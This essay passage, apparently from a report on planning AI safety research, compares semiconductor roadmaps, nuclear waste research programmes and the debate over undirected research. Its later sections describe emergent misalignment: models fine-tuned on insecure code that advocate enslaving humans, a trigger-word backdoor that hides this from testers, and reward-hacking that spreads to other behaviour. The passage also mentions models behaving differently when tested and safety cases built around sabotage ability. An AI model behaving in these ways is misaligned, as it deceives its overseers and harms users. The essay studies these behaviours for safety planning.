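Each of eleven technical areas had a team that turned these targets into more specific ones. The lithography team, which dealt with printing patterns on chips, had to work out how precisely one layer must line up with the next. It then compared technologies that might achieve that precision, including x-rays, electron beams and ion beams.

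Engineers called the red cells "red bricks". Kahng (2002), in *ITRS-2001 Overview*, defines a red brick as a requirement with no known solution, or as something that requires billions of dollars of research. The red bricks helped people decide where to put that money. Sematech, a research consortium of chip makers, judged proposed projects by whether and where they fitted into the roadmap. Sandia looked for parts of the roadmap where its expertise would help. Equipment suppliers could see what their customers would need and by when.

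The safety team could colour its own timetable in the same way. The automatic block would be white, since any competent engineer could build it. Measuring how well the model sabotages code would be red if the model might hide its ability, because no one can reliably rule that out. The team would then have little reason to rely on the six months in the timetable.

In 1998 the industry associations of five regions turned the American plan into the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). The 1999 edition separated near-term targets, up to 2005, from long-term ones, and Semiconductor Digest reported that the long-term tables looked like a "red-box" wall. In the ITRS executive summary of about 2001, most of the red areas were now less than five years away.

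Some red cells turned out to have good solutions. As transistors shrank, the insulating layer inside them became so thin that current leaked through it. The roadmap set the target for this layer as an equivalent oxide thickness, meaning the thickness of silicon dioxide that would have the same electrical effect. A layer of another material with thickness *t* and dielectric constant *k* counts as *t* × 3.9/*k*, where 3.9 is the constant for silicon dioxide. Three nanometres of a material with a constant of 20 count as about 0.6 nanometres. In 2007 Intel began selling chips with an insulator based on hafnium, which could be thicker and leak less. This fit within the roadmap because the target specified the electrical effect and left the choice of material open.

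The industry missed other targets. According to Kahng, the 2001 edition called for processor frequency to double every three years until 2010, an eightfold increase over nine years. Without further innovation, he expected it to double every four years until 2005 and every six years after that, an increase of about 3.6 times. Innovation therefore had to supply the remaining factor of more than two. Instead, clock speeds levelled off in the middle of the decade because the chips got too hot, and manufacturers put several processors on each chip. The target showed how much innovation the industry needed, but setting it didn't guarantee that the innovation would happen.

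The last edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) appeared in 2016. Its part on shrinking transistors, ITRS's *More Moore* (2015), still listed challenges as far ahead as 2030, but the shared plan had become much less useful. The names of chip generations, such as "7 nanometres", no longer matched the size of any particular part of a transistor, so the central target had lost much of its meaning. Only four companies were still trying to make the most advanced chips, and they had less reason to plan in public. Phones, data centres and sensors also needed different improvements, which a single schedule for shrinking transistors couldn't cover.

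The broader International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) replaced the ITRS. IRDS (2022) claims that the move to three-dimensional transistors was going as the 2013 ITRS had predicted. This is some evidence that the forecasters did well, although the companies making the transistors had helped write the forecast. Nobody can say how quickly chips would have improved without a roadmap, because the whole industry had one.

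The semiconductor case supports putting dates on needs in AI safety and marking the ones nobody knows how to meet. It is a poor guide to choosing the needs, because customers could tell whether a chip was smaller, faster or cheaper. People planning nuclear waste disposal have a harder problem, since they have to argue that a repository will be safe long after everyone involved has died.

### How American nuclear waste researchers scored their questions

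Repository planners start from a catalogue of features, events and processes, or FEPs, that could affect a repository. A feature is a part of the system, such as a waste container or the surrounding rock. An earthquake is an event, and corrosion is a process. The US list had 208 entries, and the presentation *January 2019 SFWST (UFD) R&D Roadmap Update Workshop* (2019) describes it as a US adaptation of a standard list that repository programmes use worldwide.

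In 2010 the US government suspended its plan for a nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Department of Energy then had no site for the waste, so it planned research on three types of rock that might eventually hold a repository: clay-rich rock, crystalline rock such as granite, and salt. *DOE SFWST Campaign R&D Roadmap Update* (Sevougian, Mariner and colleagues, 2019) describes how the department ranked this research in 2012 and again in 2019.

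For the 2012 roadmap, experts turned the 208 entries into 354 research issues, because the same entry could matter more in one kind of rock than another. They scored each issue on its importance to the safety case and on how well scientists already understood it. They also gave extra weight to issues that mattered for certain decisions, especially the choice of a site. Sixty-eight issues ranked as high priority, 83 as medium and 86 as low, and the other 117 scored zero.

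A zero could mean that existing knowledge was good enough, that research on another issue would cover this one, or that nobody could study it without a site. In the last case, the issue will need attention once somebody chooses a site, and a team that records only the zero could easily forget it.

In 2019, more than 50 experts met for three days in Las Vegas and scored 109 research activities instead of issues. Sevougian and colleagues explain that scientists rarely design an experiment around a single FEP. For example, one heater test in an underground laboratory can provide evidence about heat, water, chemistry and rock strength. The experts scored the activities with the following matrix, in which level 5 means fundamental gaps in methods or data and level 1 means well understood.

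| Importance to the safety case | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |

The evaluation of ordinary Portland cement was one item that reached the top corner. Builders would spray cement on the tunnel walls, where it would touch steel, clay and rock at high temperatures and pressures. The experts rated the evaluation highly important because the cement's reactions with these materials could open a path for water through the damaged rock around the tunnel. They put it at level 5 because researchers were still collecting basic data, such as whether cement slows the corrosion of steel. If the experiments moved it to level 4, its priority would drop to medium-high.

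The matrix leaves out two of the three ITN factors, tractability and neglectedness, so its scores don't depend on how hard the research is or who else is doing it. The experts didn't formally consider cost either. Sevougian and colleagues say cost matters less at this early stage but clearly matters in each year's budget. After the workshop, they thought a measure of effort would be very useful.

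Less obviously, switching from issues to activities also made the list partly bottom-up, even though people scored it by importance to a safety case. The programme's technical leads drew up the first list of activities, mostly from work already under way, and many of the people scoring it worked in the programme. Of the 109 activities, 23 came out as high priority and 35 as medium-high, so more than half were in the top two of four classes. In 2012, only 19% of the issues had been high priority. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, and some important gaps may have been getting attention by the time the activities were scored.

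The organisers checked the activities against the old catalogue and found 19 high- or medium-priority entries that no current activity covered. Nine concerned rock outside the repository's own layer, which depends on the site, and most of the other ten concerned chemistry that the programme was taking from published work. This is reassuring, and the check takes little enough effort that any team could copy it. The experts also added "gap activities" for work they thought necessary but nobody was doing yet.

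The catalogue didn't prevent every mistake, because a low score can rest on an assumption that later fails. In 2012, the experts gave criticality, a nuclear chain reaction inside the waste, a low priority because they expected most of the fuel to go into a type of canister planned for Yucca Mountain. Power companies instead loaded much of it into larger, hotter canisters designed for storage and transport. By 2019, researchers were studying whether to bury those canisters directly, and the change in design had made criticality a high priority.

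The dates in the American roadmap were fairly flexible. The 2019 workshop aimed for a model of the whole repository with basic capabilities by 2022, but some of the activities it scored could take decades. Sandia National Laboratories' *SFWST Disposal Research R&D 5-Year Plan* (2020) turned the priorities into a plan that staff would update every year as they finished work and found new gaps. A further update followed in August 2023. There was no site to approve, so the researchers had no licensing decision to prepare for.

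### Sweden's three-yearly programme

Sweden does have a site and a licensing process. Swedish law requires nuclear reactor owners to present a research programme every three years, and their jointly owned waste company, SKB, prepares it. SKB (2025) announced its eighteenth programme, which covers the company's plans for the next six years.

The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority reviews each programme and advises the government, which can attach conditions. Milkas (2025), a campaign group that criticises SKB's plans, quotes the authority's finding that the 2022 programme had followed the conditions set for the previous one. Other bodies also comment, including Stockholm University, whose *Yttrande avseende Strålsäkerhetsmyndighetens granskning av SKB:s Fud-program 2025* (2025) covers, among other things, the chapter on canisters for spent fuel. In March 2026 the authority recommended that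 the government accept the 2025 programme as meeting the owners' legal duty (*Strålsäkerhetsmyndighetens yttrande över Fud-program 2025*, 2026).

The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority also funds research itself. The rules it announced for 2025 bar grant holders from using the money to pay anyone who has worked for SKB or its Finnish counterpart in the past two years. Applicants also can't have already done similar research for either company. The authority can therefore get a second opinion from people with no recent financial tie to the programme under review. But in a small country with few corrosion experts, these rules probably exclude some of the best-informed people.

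### The dispute over copper

SKB plans to seal spent fuel in iron inserts inside copper canisters and bury them about 500 metres down at Forsmark, on the Baltic coast. Bentonite, a clay that swells when wet, will fill the space between each canister and the solid rock. The copper is 50 millimetres thick and the canisters have to last for 100,000 years, so if the copper corroded evenly, it could lose no more than half a micron a year on average.

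SKB's argument depends on copper reacting very little without oxygen. After workers seal the tunnels, bacteria, minerals and corrosion use up the oxygen left inside. The main threat is then sulphide in the groundwater, and the clay lets very little of it through.

In 1986 Gunnar Hultquist, a corrosion scientist at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, reported that copper in pure, oxygen-free water gave off hydrogen. This suggested that the water itself was corroding the copper. According to standard chemical data, such a reaction should stop once a negligible amount of hydrogen has built up. Hultquist and his colleagues argued that it could continue if the hydrogen escaped. Other laboratories that repeated the experiment got conflicting results.

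SKB applied for a licence in 2011. The next year the regulator, the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, published an outside review, *Corrosion of copper canister* (2012), which took the challenge further. The reviewers argued that copper does react with water, especially when the groundwater contains chlorides, and that SKB's corrosion model was too simple and needed experimental data. They also argued that copper could fail without wearing away evenly, either through stress corrosion cracking, where chemical and mechanical stress together cause cracks, or through embrittlement, where hydrogen or sulphur makes the metal brittle. They wrote that SKB had dismissed stress corrosion cracking on a "vague basis" and had not considered embrittlement in its safety assessment.

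These objections were potentially more serious than slightly faster uniform corrosion. A thick wall protects well against slow, uniform metal loss, but a crack can go through it while the rest of the metal stays almost intact.

In January 2018 a court that reviews environmental permits told the government that it accepted the site, the rock and the clay, but wanted more evidence about the canister (SKB, *The Land and Environment Court's statement in the environmental licensing process*). The court raised five issues: corrosion in oxygen-free water, pitting, stress corrosion cracking, hydrogen embrittlement, and the effect of radiation on the last three. SKB's managing director conceded that the company had not fully answered the court's questions about the canister.

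The regulator had reached a different conclusion from much the same evidence. According to MKG, a Swedish environmental group that scrutinises nuclear waste plans and opposed the application, the regulator thought the canister problems were not serious and that SKB could probably solve them at a later stage. The court wanted answers first. The law partly explains the difference. Swedish nuclear legislation requires SKB to get approval for each new step and update its safety analysis each time, so a regulator can reasonably leave some questions for later, whereas the court was advising on a permit for the whole project.

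In *Further documentation will provide clearer answers regarding the copper canister*, SKB replied that the issues were "not new" and that it had been working on them for several years. It still believed that none of them would damage the canisters enough to affect long-term safety. In 2019 SKB submitted new experiments, calculations and analyses in about twenty reports and scientific papers. The regulator asked outside experts to examine them, including Scully and Hicks, whose 2019 review appears in *SSM's external experts' reviews of SKB's report on supplementary information*.

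The government granted the licence in January 2022. The Land and Environment Court later gave permission to start construction, according to Global Construction Review's *Sweden gets go ahead for 11bn nuclear waste plan*. In January 2025 SKB applied for approval of its preliminary safety report, another step it must complete before putting any fuel underground. The research programme continues during this process.

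Neither the licence nor the court's doubts settles whether SKB was right about copper, but the dispute is a useful test of the research list. The list included the main items. The American catalogue, which comes from the same international tradition, had separate entries for general corrosion, pitting, stress corrosion cracking and a form of hydrogen damage. All four scored 4.34 in 2012, above the cut-off of 3.5 for high priority. By its own account, SKB had also studied most of the court's issues before 2018.

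According to the reviewers, the company's mistake was to consider some of these mechanisms and decide they didn't need detailed treatment. A catalogue can prompt people to consider embrittlement, but it can't ensure that they have a good reason for setting it aside. In the American programme, criticality had also been on the list, with a low score. So a team that wants to find its worst omissions should probably spend less time adding to its list and more time getting outsiders to challenge the reasons for its low scores.

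SKB had reasons to be sceptical of Hultquist's result, which conflicted with well-established chemistry, and paying to settle every such objection could have wasted a great deal of money. But the premise he challenged supported a barrier that had to last 100,000 years, and a few careful experiments by independent laboratories would have cost very little compared with a repository. The court asked for better answers 32 years after the first challenge. If SKB had tried earlier to agree with its critics on an experiment that both sides would accept, it might have avoided much of the argument.

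Strömberg, Calota and colleagues at the regulator later drew a related lesson. They argue that the review of an application should use points raised by stakeholders and decision-makers as well as the applicant's information. For copper, the regulator asked how much damage the disputed mechanisms could do over a long enough period, rather than whether anyone could rule them out altogether. That is a sensible way to keep such an argument from going on for ever, because a real mechanism can still be too slow to matter.

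### What carries over to AI

An AI developer could easily copy much of this. It could give each premise an owner and a date, mark the premises nobody knows how to support, record why it leaves out each item, and set aside money for critics who haven't worked for it recently. But the nuclear programmes relied on four advantages that AI developers lack.

The most important advantage nuclear waste research has over AI safety research is stable physics. Hultquist's 1986 experiment on copper still counts because SKB will bury the same element. A developer may learn very little about the next model from a red-team result for the current one. Levels of knowledge in the American roadmap could mostly be expected to improve as evidence accumulated, whereas an AI team's score can fall as soon as a new model arrives. Each piece of evidence therefore needs an expiry condition, such as a new model or wider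 access to the company's systems. A model might also recognise a test and behave differently, while a canister corrodes in the same way whether or not anyone is watching.

AI safety researchers have no agreed catalogue of hazards, only partial lists such as UK AISI's 14 problems. Nuclear waste repository programmes in several countries spent decades compiling theirs. AI developers could start by pooling their incident records and the assumptions behind their safety cases, though their list would be less complete than the nuclear one for a long time.

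Swedish reactor owners also have to present their programme, and the licensing process let a court tell the government that the evidence wasn't good enough. The senior reviewers in OpenAI's guidelines can veto a training run, but they work for the company that wants to train the model. A developer could get closer to the Swedish arrangement by agreeing in advance to publish its open questions and to delay a release until an outside body has seen the answers. The agreement would still be weaker than a law if the developer could cancel it.

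Spent fuel can stay in interim storage while people debate the copper canisters, and SKB was able to take more than a year to answer the court. An AI developer facing competitors may have only a few months. Calendar dates are also less useful for AI, because a model that invalidates a safety argument can arrive earlier than the plan assumed.

A developer can tie its deadlines to capabilities instead. In the timetable above, the company needs 16 months to build a safety case for a coding assistant. Suppose the case has to be ready before the assistant becomes as good at sabotage as the present red team, and the assistant's score on a reliable measure of sabotage ability doubles every eight months. The score will quadruple in 16 months, so the company has to start by the time the assistant reaches a quarter of the red team's score. If the score doubles every four months, the company has to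 start by the time it reaches a sixteenth, when the assistant may still fail nearly every sabotage task and the research is hardest to justify to its funders.

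## What undirected research finds that a derived list leaves out

A team that works back from a safety claim lists only questions that somebody already knows how to connect to the claim. People who study whatever interests them sometimes find things that nobody would have thought to connect to the claim. People have disputed how often this happens, and what it costs, since the Second World War.

### The case for research without a target

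The best-known case is *Science The Endless Frontier* (Bush, 1945), a report to the US president by Vannevar Bush, who had run American military research during World War II. Bush wrote that science advances on a broad front through "the free play of free intellects", with people choosing their own subjects out of curiosity. He thought basic research, done "without thought of practical ends", produces general knowledge that helps with many practical problems, though it may not completely solve any of them.

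In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley argue that measuring progress towards an ambitious goal often fails to reward the steps that lead there. Their example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around your fingers when you pull them apart. To get free, you first have to push your fingers together, so somebody who judged each move by the distance between their fingers would never escape. Lehman and Stanley also argue that the more ambitious the goal, the harder it is to write down a measure that rewards the right steps.

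The political scientist Donald Stokes objected to the way Bush separated curiosity from usefulness. In *Completing the Bush Model*, he points out that Louis Pasteur wanted both to understand disease at the most fundamental level and to stop milk from spoiling and sheep from dying of anthrax. Pasteur belongs at both ends of a line running from basic to applied research, so Stokes replaced the line with two questions. He asked whether researchers are looking for fundamental understanding and whether they have a practical use in mind. Niels Bohr wanted only understanding from his work on the atom, Thomas Edison wanted only a practical use from his work on lighting, and Pasteur wanted both.

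Edison's case also shows what a purely practical team can miss. One night he noticed an odd effect while heating a filament in a vacuum, wrote it down in his notebook, and went back to his work on lighting. Stokes credits the historian Nathan Rosenberg with observing that Edison might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the electron if he had investigated the effect.

Stokes also thought that Bush's theory was popular partly for political reasons. Scientists wanted the government to keep paying for research after the war but to stop controlling what they studied. The theory suited them because it held that useful results come from leaving scientists alone. That is a good reason to check the theory against data, though it doesn't make the theory false.

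### Tracing successes back to their sources

*Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), a US Department of Defense study from the 1960s, examined 20 military systems, including missiles, torpedoes, a cargo aircraft and a navigation satellite. For each system, a team of specialists listed the technology that its predecessor had lacked and traced it back to "events", each made up of a new idea and the work that first tested it. The teams found 710 events.

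Very few of the events came from undirected research. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who helped lead the project, reported in *Science* in 1967 that 91% of the events were technology and 9% were science. Only 0.3%, or about two of the 710, were undirected science. A recognised defence need had motivated nearly 95% of all the events.

The National Science Foundation, which funds a great deal of undirected research, commissioned *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). The study traced the events that led to five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (used in computer memory) and matrix isolation (a technique in chemistry). About 70% of those events were "non-mission" research, done to understand something, with no particular application in mind.

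In 1976 Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps asked the same question about medicine. They had physicians choose the ten most important recent advances in treating the heart and lungs, then worked with consultants to pick out 529 articles that had been essential to those advances. Of these, 41% reported work that was not clinically oriented at the time, and 62% reported basic research. The two figures differ because Comroe and Dripps counted any study of mechanisms as basic, even if the researcher was trying to cure a disease. At least 21% of the articles were therefore both basic and clinically oriented, like Pasteur's work.

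Funders cited the 62% figure for decades. According to Times Higher Education's *Key basic research study proves fatally ambiguous* (2003), Jonathan Grant of the research organisation Rand and his colleagues then examined the method and found it too ambiguous to rely on. The percentage depends on which articles experts judge to be essential and which they judge to be basic, so other experts may well get a different one.

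All three studies start from successes. In 2017, Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat started instead from more than 365,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had awarded over 27 years, and looked for patents linked to each one. About 10% of the grants produced a patent directly, while about 30% produced an article that a later patent cited. Basic grants were as likely as applied ones to produce such an article.

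This is the most useful of the four results for a funder, because it includes the grants that led nowhere. But a citation in a patent doesn't show that the patent depended on the article, or that the patent was useful. The NIH also exists to improve health, so it probably made many of its basic grants with some use in mind. The finding supports funding basic research on disease more than it supports letting people study anything they like.

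### Why Hindsight and TRACES disagree

Hindsight and TRACES asked nearly the same question and got 0.3% and 70%. Their designs differed in several ways.

| | Hindsight | TRACES |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsor | Department of Defense | National Science Foundation |
| What the teams traced | Improvements on earlier military systems | New inventions, mostly civilian |
| How far back they went | 1945 | The 1850s |
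| What counted as an event | A new idea and the work testing it, if the older system lacked the result | Any major research or development that led to the invention |
| What counted as undirected | Work outside any larger programme run by an agency with a mission | Work done for understanding, without special regard for its application |

The usual explanation is that the time window was too short. Hindsight itself found that directed basic research took about nine years to reach a weapon system and that some undirected research took 20 or more. The teams looked only at work done after 1945, and many of the systems dated from the 1950s and early 1960s, so they would have missed most of the slower research.

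TRACES provides enough data to estimate how much this matters. Of its non-mission events, 70% happened more than 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of its mission-oriented events. Suppose 70 out of 100 events were non-mission and the other 30 had the same timing as mission-oriented events. Ignoring events more than 20 years before the innovation leaves about 21 non-mission events and 19 others, so the non-mission share falls from 70% to 53%. With a ten-year window it falls to 48%, which is still far above 0.3%.

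Most of the difference must therefore come from what the teams traced and what they counted. Hindsight left out everything that the old system and the new one had in common. An engineer who improves a missile uses Newton's laws, but so did the engineer who built the previous missile, so the comparison leaves those laws out. Hindsight's definition of an event also favoured work that somebody had tried to apply. TRACES favoured non-mission research, because each team sorted events for itself and a strict reader could label research as non-mission merely because it wasn't meant for one specific product.

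Both studies also weighted every event equally. The transistor, one of the few scientific events Hindsight found, changed almost every later weapon system but counted no more than a better torpedo seal.

The final report on Hindsight warned readers not to take its findings as a rejection of very fundamental research, and called it doubtful that anyone could have invented the transistor without knowing wave mechanics. It also singled out four groups of scientific work on which many systems relied: information theory, inertial guidance, rocket propulsion and transistors. Most of this research was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew in detail what was holding engineers back, so Stokes could have used it as an example of use-inspired basic research.

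Whether Hindsight or TRACES is the better guide for a safety team depends on what the team ultimately wants to show. Extending the present safety case to a slightly more capable model is like improving a missile, and Hindsight suggests that people who know the problem will supply nearly everything needed. Showing that people can trust an AI system whose work they can't check is more like inventing the electron microscope. TRACES suggests that people with other aims will do much of the groundwork for that, but that they may need 20 or 30 years.

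### The maze experiment

Lehman and Stanley tested their argument by evolving simulated robots to get through a maze. A small neural network steers each robot, using the distances to nearby walls and the rough direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm tries many networks, keeps those with the best scores and makes altered copies of them.

In one version, a robot's score depends on how close it is to the goal when time runs out. In the other, the goal doesn't affect the score at all. The robot scores well for finishing somewhere that earlier robots didn't. The algorithm finds the *k* earlier or current robots that finished nearest to it and averages their distances:

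*ρ*(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, *μ*₁) + … + dist(*x*, *μ*ₖ)]

Here *x* is the robot's final position and each *μ* is the final position of one of its neighbours. A high score means few robots have ended up nearby. For comparison, Lehman and Stanley ran a version that assigned scores at random. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

| What the score rewarded | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze with two outer walls removed |
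| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finishing somewhere new | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Finishing near the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Nothing (random scores) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | Not tried |

The hard maze has dead ends that come close to the goal. When the search rewarded closeness to the goal, its robots kept ending up in these dead ends, because the way out led further from the goal and so lowered their score. When the search rewarded novelty, its robots explored the dead ends and then reached other parts of the maze. Even in the medium maze, where both methods always worked, rewarding novelty took about 18,000 attempts on average, while rewarding closeness took about 56,000.

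The result holds beyond one maze. When Lehman and Stanley evolved a two-legged walking robot, novelty search produced walkers that covered 4.0 metres on average, against 2.9 metres for those rewarded for distance. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* reports that novelty search also did better on a wide variety of randomly generated problems.

The maze experiment is still a poor model of research policy because research has no equivalent of the maze's outer walls. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of those walls, robots could finish somewhere new by wandering off across empty space, and novelty search succeeded only 5% of the time. Research on AI models is similarly open-ended, since there are endless new facts to find about a language model and most of them don't matter.

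Each attempt in a simulation also takes very little time or effort. Novelty search needed about 35,000 attempts to solve the hard maze, while a safety team might complete five projects in a year. It is also easy to check by computer whether a robot has reached the goal, whereas much of the difficulty with safety cases is that nobody can tell when a premise is true.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as new. Lehman and Stanley compared robots by where they finished, which is sensible if you already know that the problem is to reach a place. When they treated robots that finished equally far from the goal as alike, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. A funder who pays for "interesting" research makes the same sort of choice, usually without writing it down.

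The most important difference is that the losing method scored each robot by its straight-line distance from the goal, instead of chaining backward from the goal. Scoring robots this way is like judging a safety team by its score on an alignment benchmark. Someone with a map of the maze could trace the route from the goal back to the entrance without being misled by a dead end. So the experiment is a good argument against chasing a score, but it bears on backward chaining only to the extent that the map is wrong. In AI safety, the map is a set of arguments that researchers have constructed, and it may well be wrong.

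Lehman and Stanley suggest using novelty to find rough solutions and an objective to improve them. They don't claim to have found a method for everything.

### Emergent misalignment

One recent AI safety finding came from outside anybody's list. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 examples that dealt only with code. In each example, a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning it.

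In ordinary conversation, the resulting model said that AI should enslave humans and gave dangerous advice to people who said they were bored. On eight questions the team picked out, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

Betley and colleagues say they found this by accident. They were studying whether a model can describe habits it learned in fine-tuning, and one of those habits was writing insecure code. When they asked the model with that habit how well aligned it was with human values, it rated itself low, so they started asking it about other things. Before publishing, they described the experiment to other researchers, who found the result surprising.

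They then ran comparisons to find out what mattered:

- A model trained on secure code stayed normal.
- So did a model trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough.
- A model trained to write insecure code only when a trigger word appeared was misaligned only when the word appeared. Anyone testing it without the word would have seen nothing wrong.

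The model also differed from a jailbroken one, which complies with harmful requests. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a model with emergent misalignment can still refuse direct requests for harmful help even as its answers to open-ended questions get worse.

Other groups soon produced the same effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports. Training a rank-1 adapter, which changes only a tiny part of the model, is enough to cause it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a case closer to real development, in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning also became misaligned in other ways.

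Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some have found features inside the models that seem to correspond to a misaligned "persona", and can strengthen or weaken the behaviour by adjusting them. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that such explanations treat language models too much like people, and that researchers should study the effect as ordinary generalisation from the training data. If a persona is responsible, a developer might get enough warning by watching a few internal features. But if the cause is how the training data relates to what the model already knows, the developer would do better to check the data before training.

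In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that emergent misalignment is broad but uneven across questions. They also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts its score on each question afterwards, which offers some hope of checking for misalignment in advance.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes work showing that the measured rate varies substantially when a different judge scores the same answers or when the threshold for "misaligned" changes. The usual measure also does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. The paper's benchmark therefore tests eight kinds of misbehaviour separately and compares each harmful training set with a harmless one of the same type.

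### Would a derived list have included it?

The finding bears on a premise that most safety arguments need and few write down: training a model on one task doesn't change how it behaves on unrelated ones. Suppose the company with the coding assistant tests it thoroughly, then fine-tunes it on the company's own code, some of which is old and insecure. The company would naturally run its coding tests again. It might not repeat its tests of honesty, because nothing about honesty has changed. (Most real code is much safer than Betley's examples, so the effect might be small or absent, but the company would have to check.)

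The same premise matters when training rewards cheating. The earlier near-term list included finding tasks on which the model earned reward by cheating. A developer can fix these tasks one at a time, and tolerate a few, if the cheating stays confined to them. But if it can spread, each task could cause misbehaviour everywhere else, and finding these tasks deserves a much higher priority.

A team working backwards in 2024 could have found the general question, because researchers had shown in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, sometimes even when the training data is harmless. A careful team would have had a premise such as "fine-tuning does not undo the model's safety training" and a project to test it.

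But the obvious test would have been to ask the fine-tuned model for harmful help and count its refusals, since that was the failure people knew about. A model like Betley's could do quite well on this test. The team might then have filled in the evidence box and moved on, even though the premise was false. So the derived list would probably have included the right premise but paired it with the wrong experiment, which is harder to notice than a missing entry.

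Betley and colleagues also had a target. They worked on AI safety, and whether models can report their own habits matters for safety. They used models they had already trained, which is typical of bottom-up research, and followed up an odd answer out of curiosity. In Stokes's scheme, their work belongs with Pasteur's. It is a better argument for giving safety researchers time to pursue odd results than for funding people with no interest in safety.

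### Remembered successes and forgotten failures

The obvious objection is that people remember undirected research when it succeeds. Nobody writes up an afternoon spent asking a model strange questions and getting dull answers. The approach is well worth it if each finding like emergent misalignment takes a hundred such afternoons, but not if it takes a million, and the finding itself doesn't show how many it took.

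Tracing successes backwards can't tell us how often undirected research leads to an invention. Even if 70% of the events behind an invention were undirected, the proportion of undirected projects that led to any invention could be 10% or 0.01%. The 70% also depends on how much undirected research there was. If 70% of all research at the time had been undirected, the figure would mean only that undirected research did as well as other research.

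Hindsight made a rough comparison of this kind for funding. From 1945 to 1963, the Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on science and technology, while industry and other agencies spent about $6 billion. If all research had been equally useful for weapons, the department would have paid for about 62% of the events, but it paid for more than 85%. This suggests that research aimed at weapons was more useful for weapons. That result is unsurprising, but the comparison does take account of the research that came to nothing.

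If Betley and colleagues had not found emergent misalignment, somebody else might have noticed it within a year, since companies and researchers were fine-tuning thousands of models in 2025. If so, their work gave the field a head start, which is valuable when models change so quickly but less valuable than a discovery nobody else would have made. By comparison, the challenge to SKB's assumptions about copper depended for years on a few people.

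The same bias affects advice about choosing undirected projects. Hindsight found that many important scientific contributions came from people other than the recognised experts. In the cases it examined, the researchers' peers disagreed about the approach, and the researchers who succeeded left the group and found new funding. Stanley and Lehman similarly suggest in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) that funders should look for proposals that divide reviewers. Both ideas are plausible, but Hindsight looked only at work that was later used in weapons. Plenty of other researchers must have broken with their peers, found new funding and turned out to be wrong.

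Forgotten failures are a problem for derived research too. A developer will remember the study that exposed a false premise and forget the four that tested premises of an argument it later abandoned. Li, Azoulay and Sampat could compare kinds of research fairly because the NIH had kept a record of every grant, including the useless ones. AI safety funders could likewise record, before each project starts, whether it came from a safety argument, existing methods or somebody's curiosity. A few years later, reviewers who don't know the projects' origins could judge what each one had changed.

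## Interpretability research, where both methods have been tried

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which a series of layers transforms into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers can record the activations, change them, and see how the output changes. The field's most ambitious goal is reverse-engineering, which means explaining the whole computation in terms a person can follow. In 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave up that goal and began choosing projects by the problems they might solve. Researchers who still wanted a complete understanding of models publicly disagreed.

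Individual neurons are hard to interpret because a network seems to represent more concepts than it has neurons, with each concept spread over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the concepts again. It converts an activation vector *h* into a much longer list *f* whose entries are nearly all zero, then builds a copy *ĥ* of the original vector from that list. In a common version, no entry of *f* can be negative and training minimises

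‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term penalises a poor copy, and the second penalises using many entries at once. Researchers hope that each entry, called a feature, will stand for one recognisable thing, such as a city or a mistake in code.

### What DeepMind learned from sparse autoencoders

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a model's activations from a small number of features. A readable description of any activation would have made a lot of other interpretability research easier. But the team mostly measured how accurate the reconstructions were at a given level of sparsity. As it explains in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), it couldn't tell how useful that accuracy was.

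One such measure is loss recovered. Suppose a model's prediction error is normally 2.0, rises to 6.0 when researchers delete one layer's activations, and is 2.2 when they substitute the autoencoder's copy. The copy has recovered 3.8 of the 4.0 points, or 95%. A new design might raise this to 97%, but nobody knew what they could do at 97% that they couldn't do at 95%. The team felt that, in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the 2023 Anthropic paper that made the approach popular, it had learned little about whether the approach would work.

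The team learned more by trying autoencoders on practical tasks, including classification. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, for instance to flag requests for help with a weapon. An ordinary probe can use every number in the activation vector, while a sparse probe uses only a few autoencoder features. The team had predicted that a probe people could understand would hold up better on data unlike its training data, such as requests that users disguise as fiction. This prediction was largely wrong. Results were also poor on unlearning, which aims to remove particular knowledge from a model. Nguyen and colleagues reported a partial exception. Their autoencoder-based classifiers seemed better at spotting personal information, though they were outperformed on English-only text.

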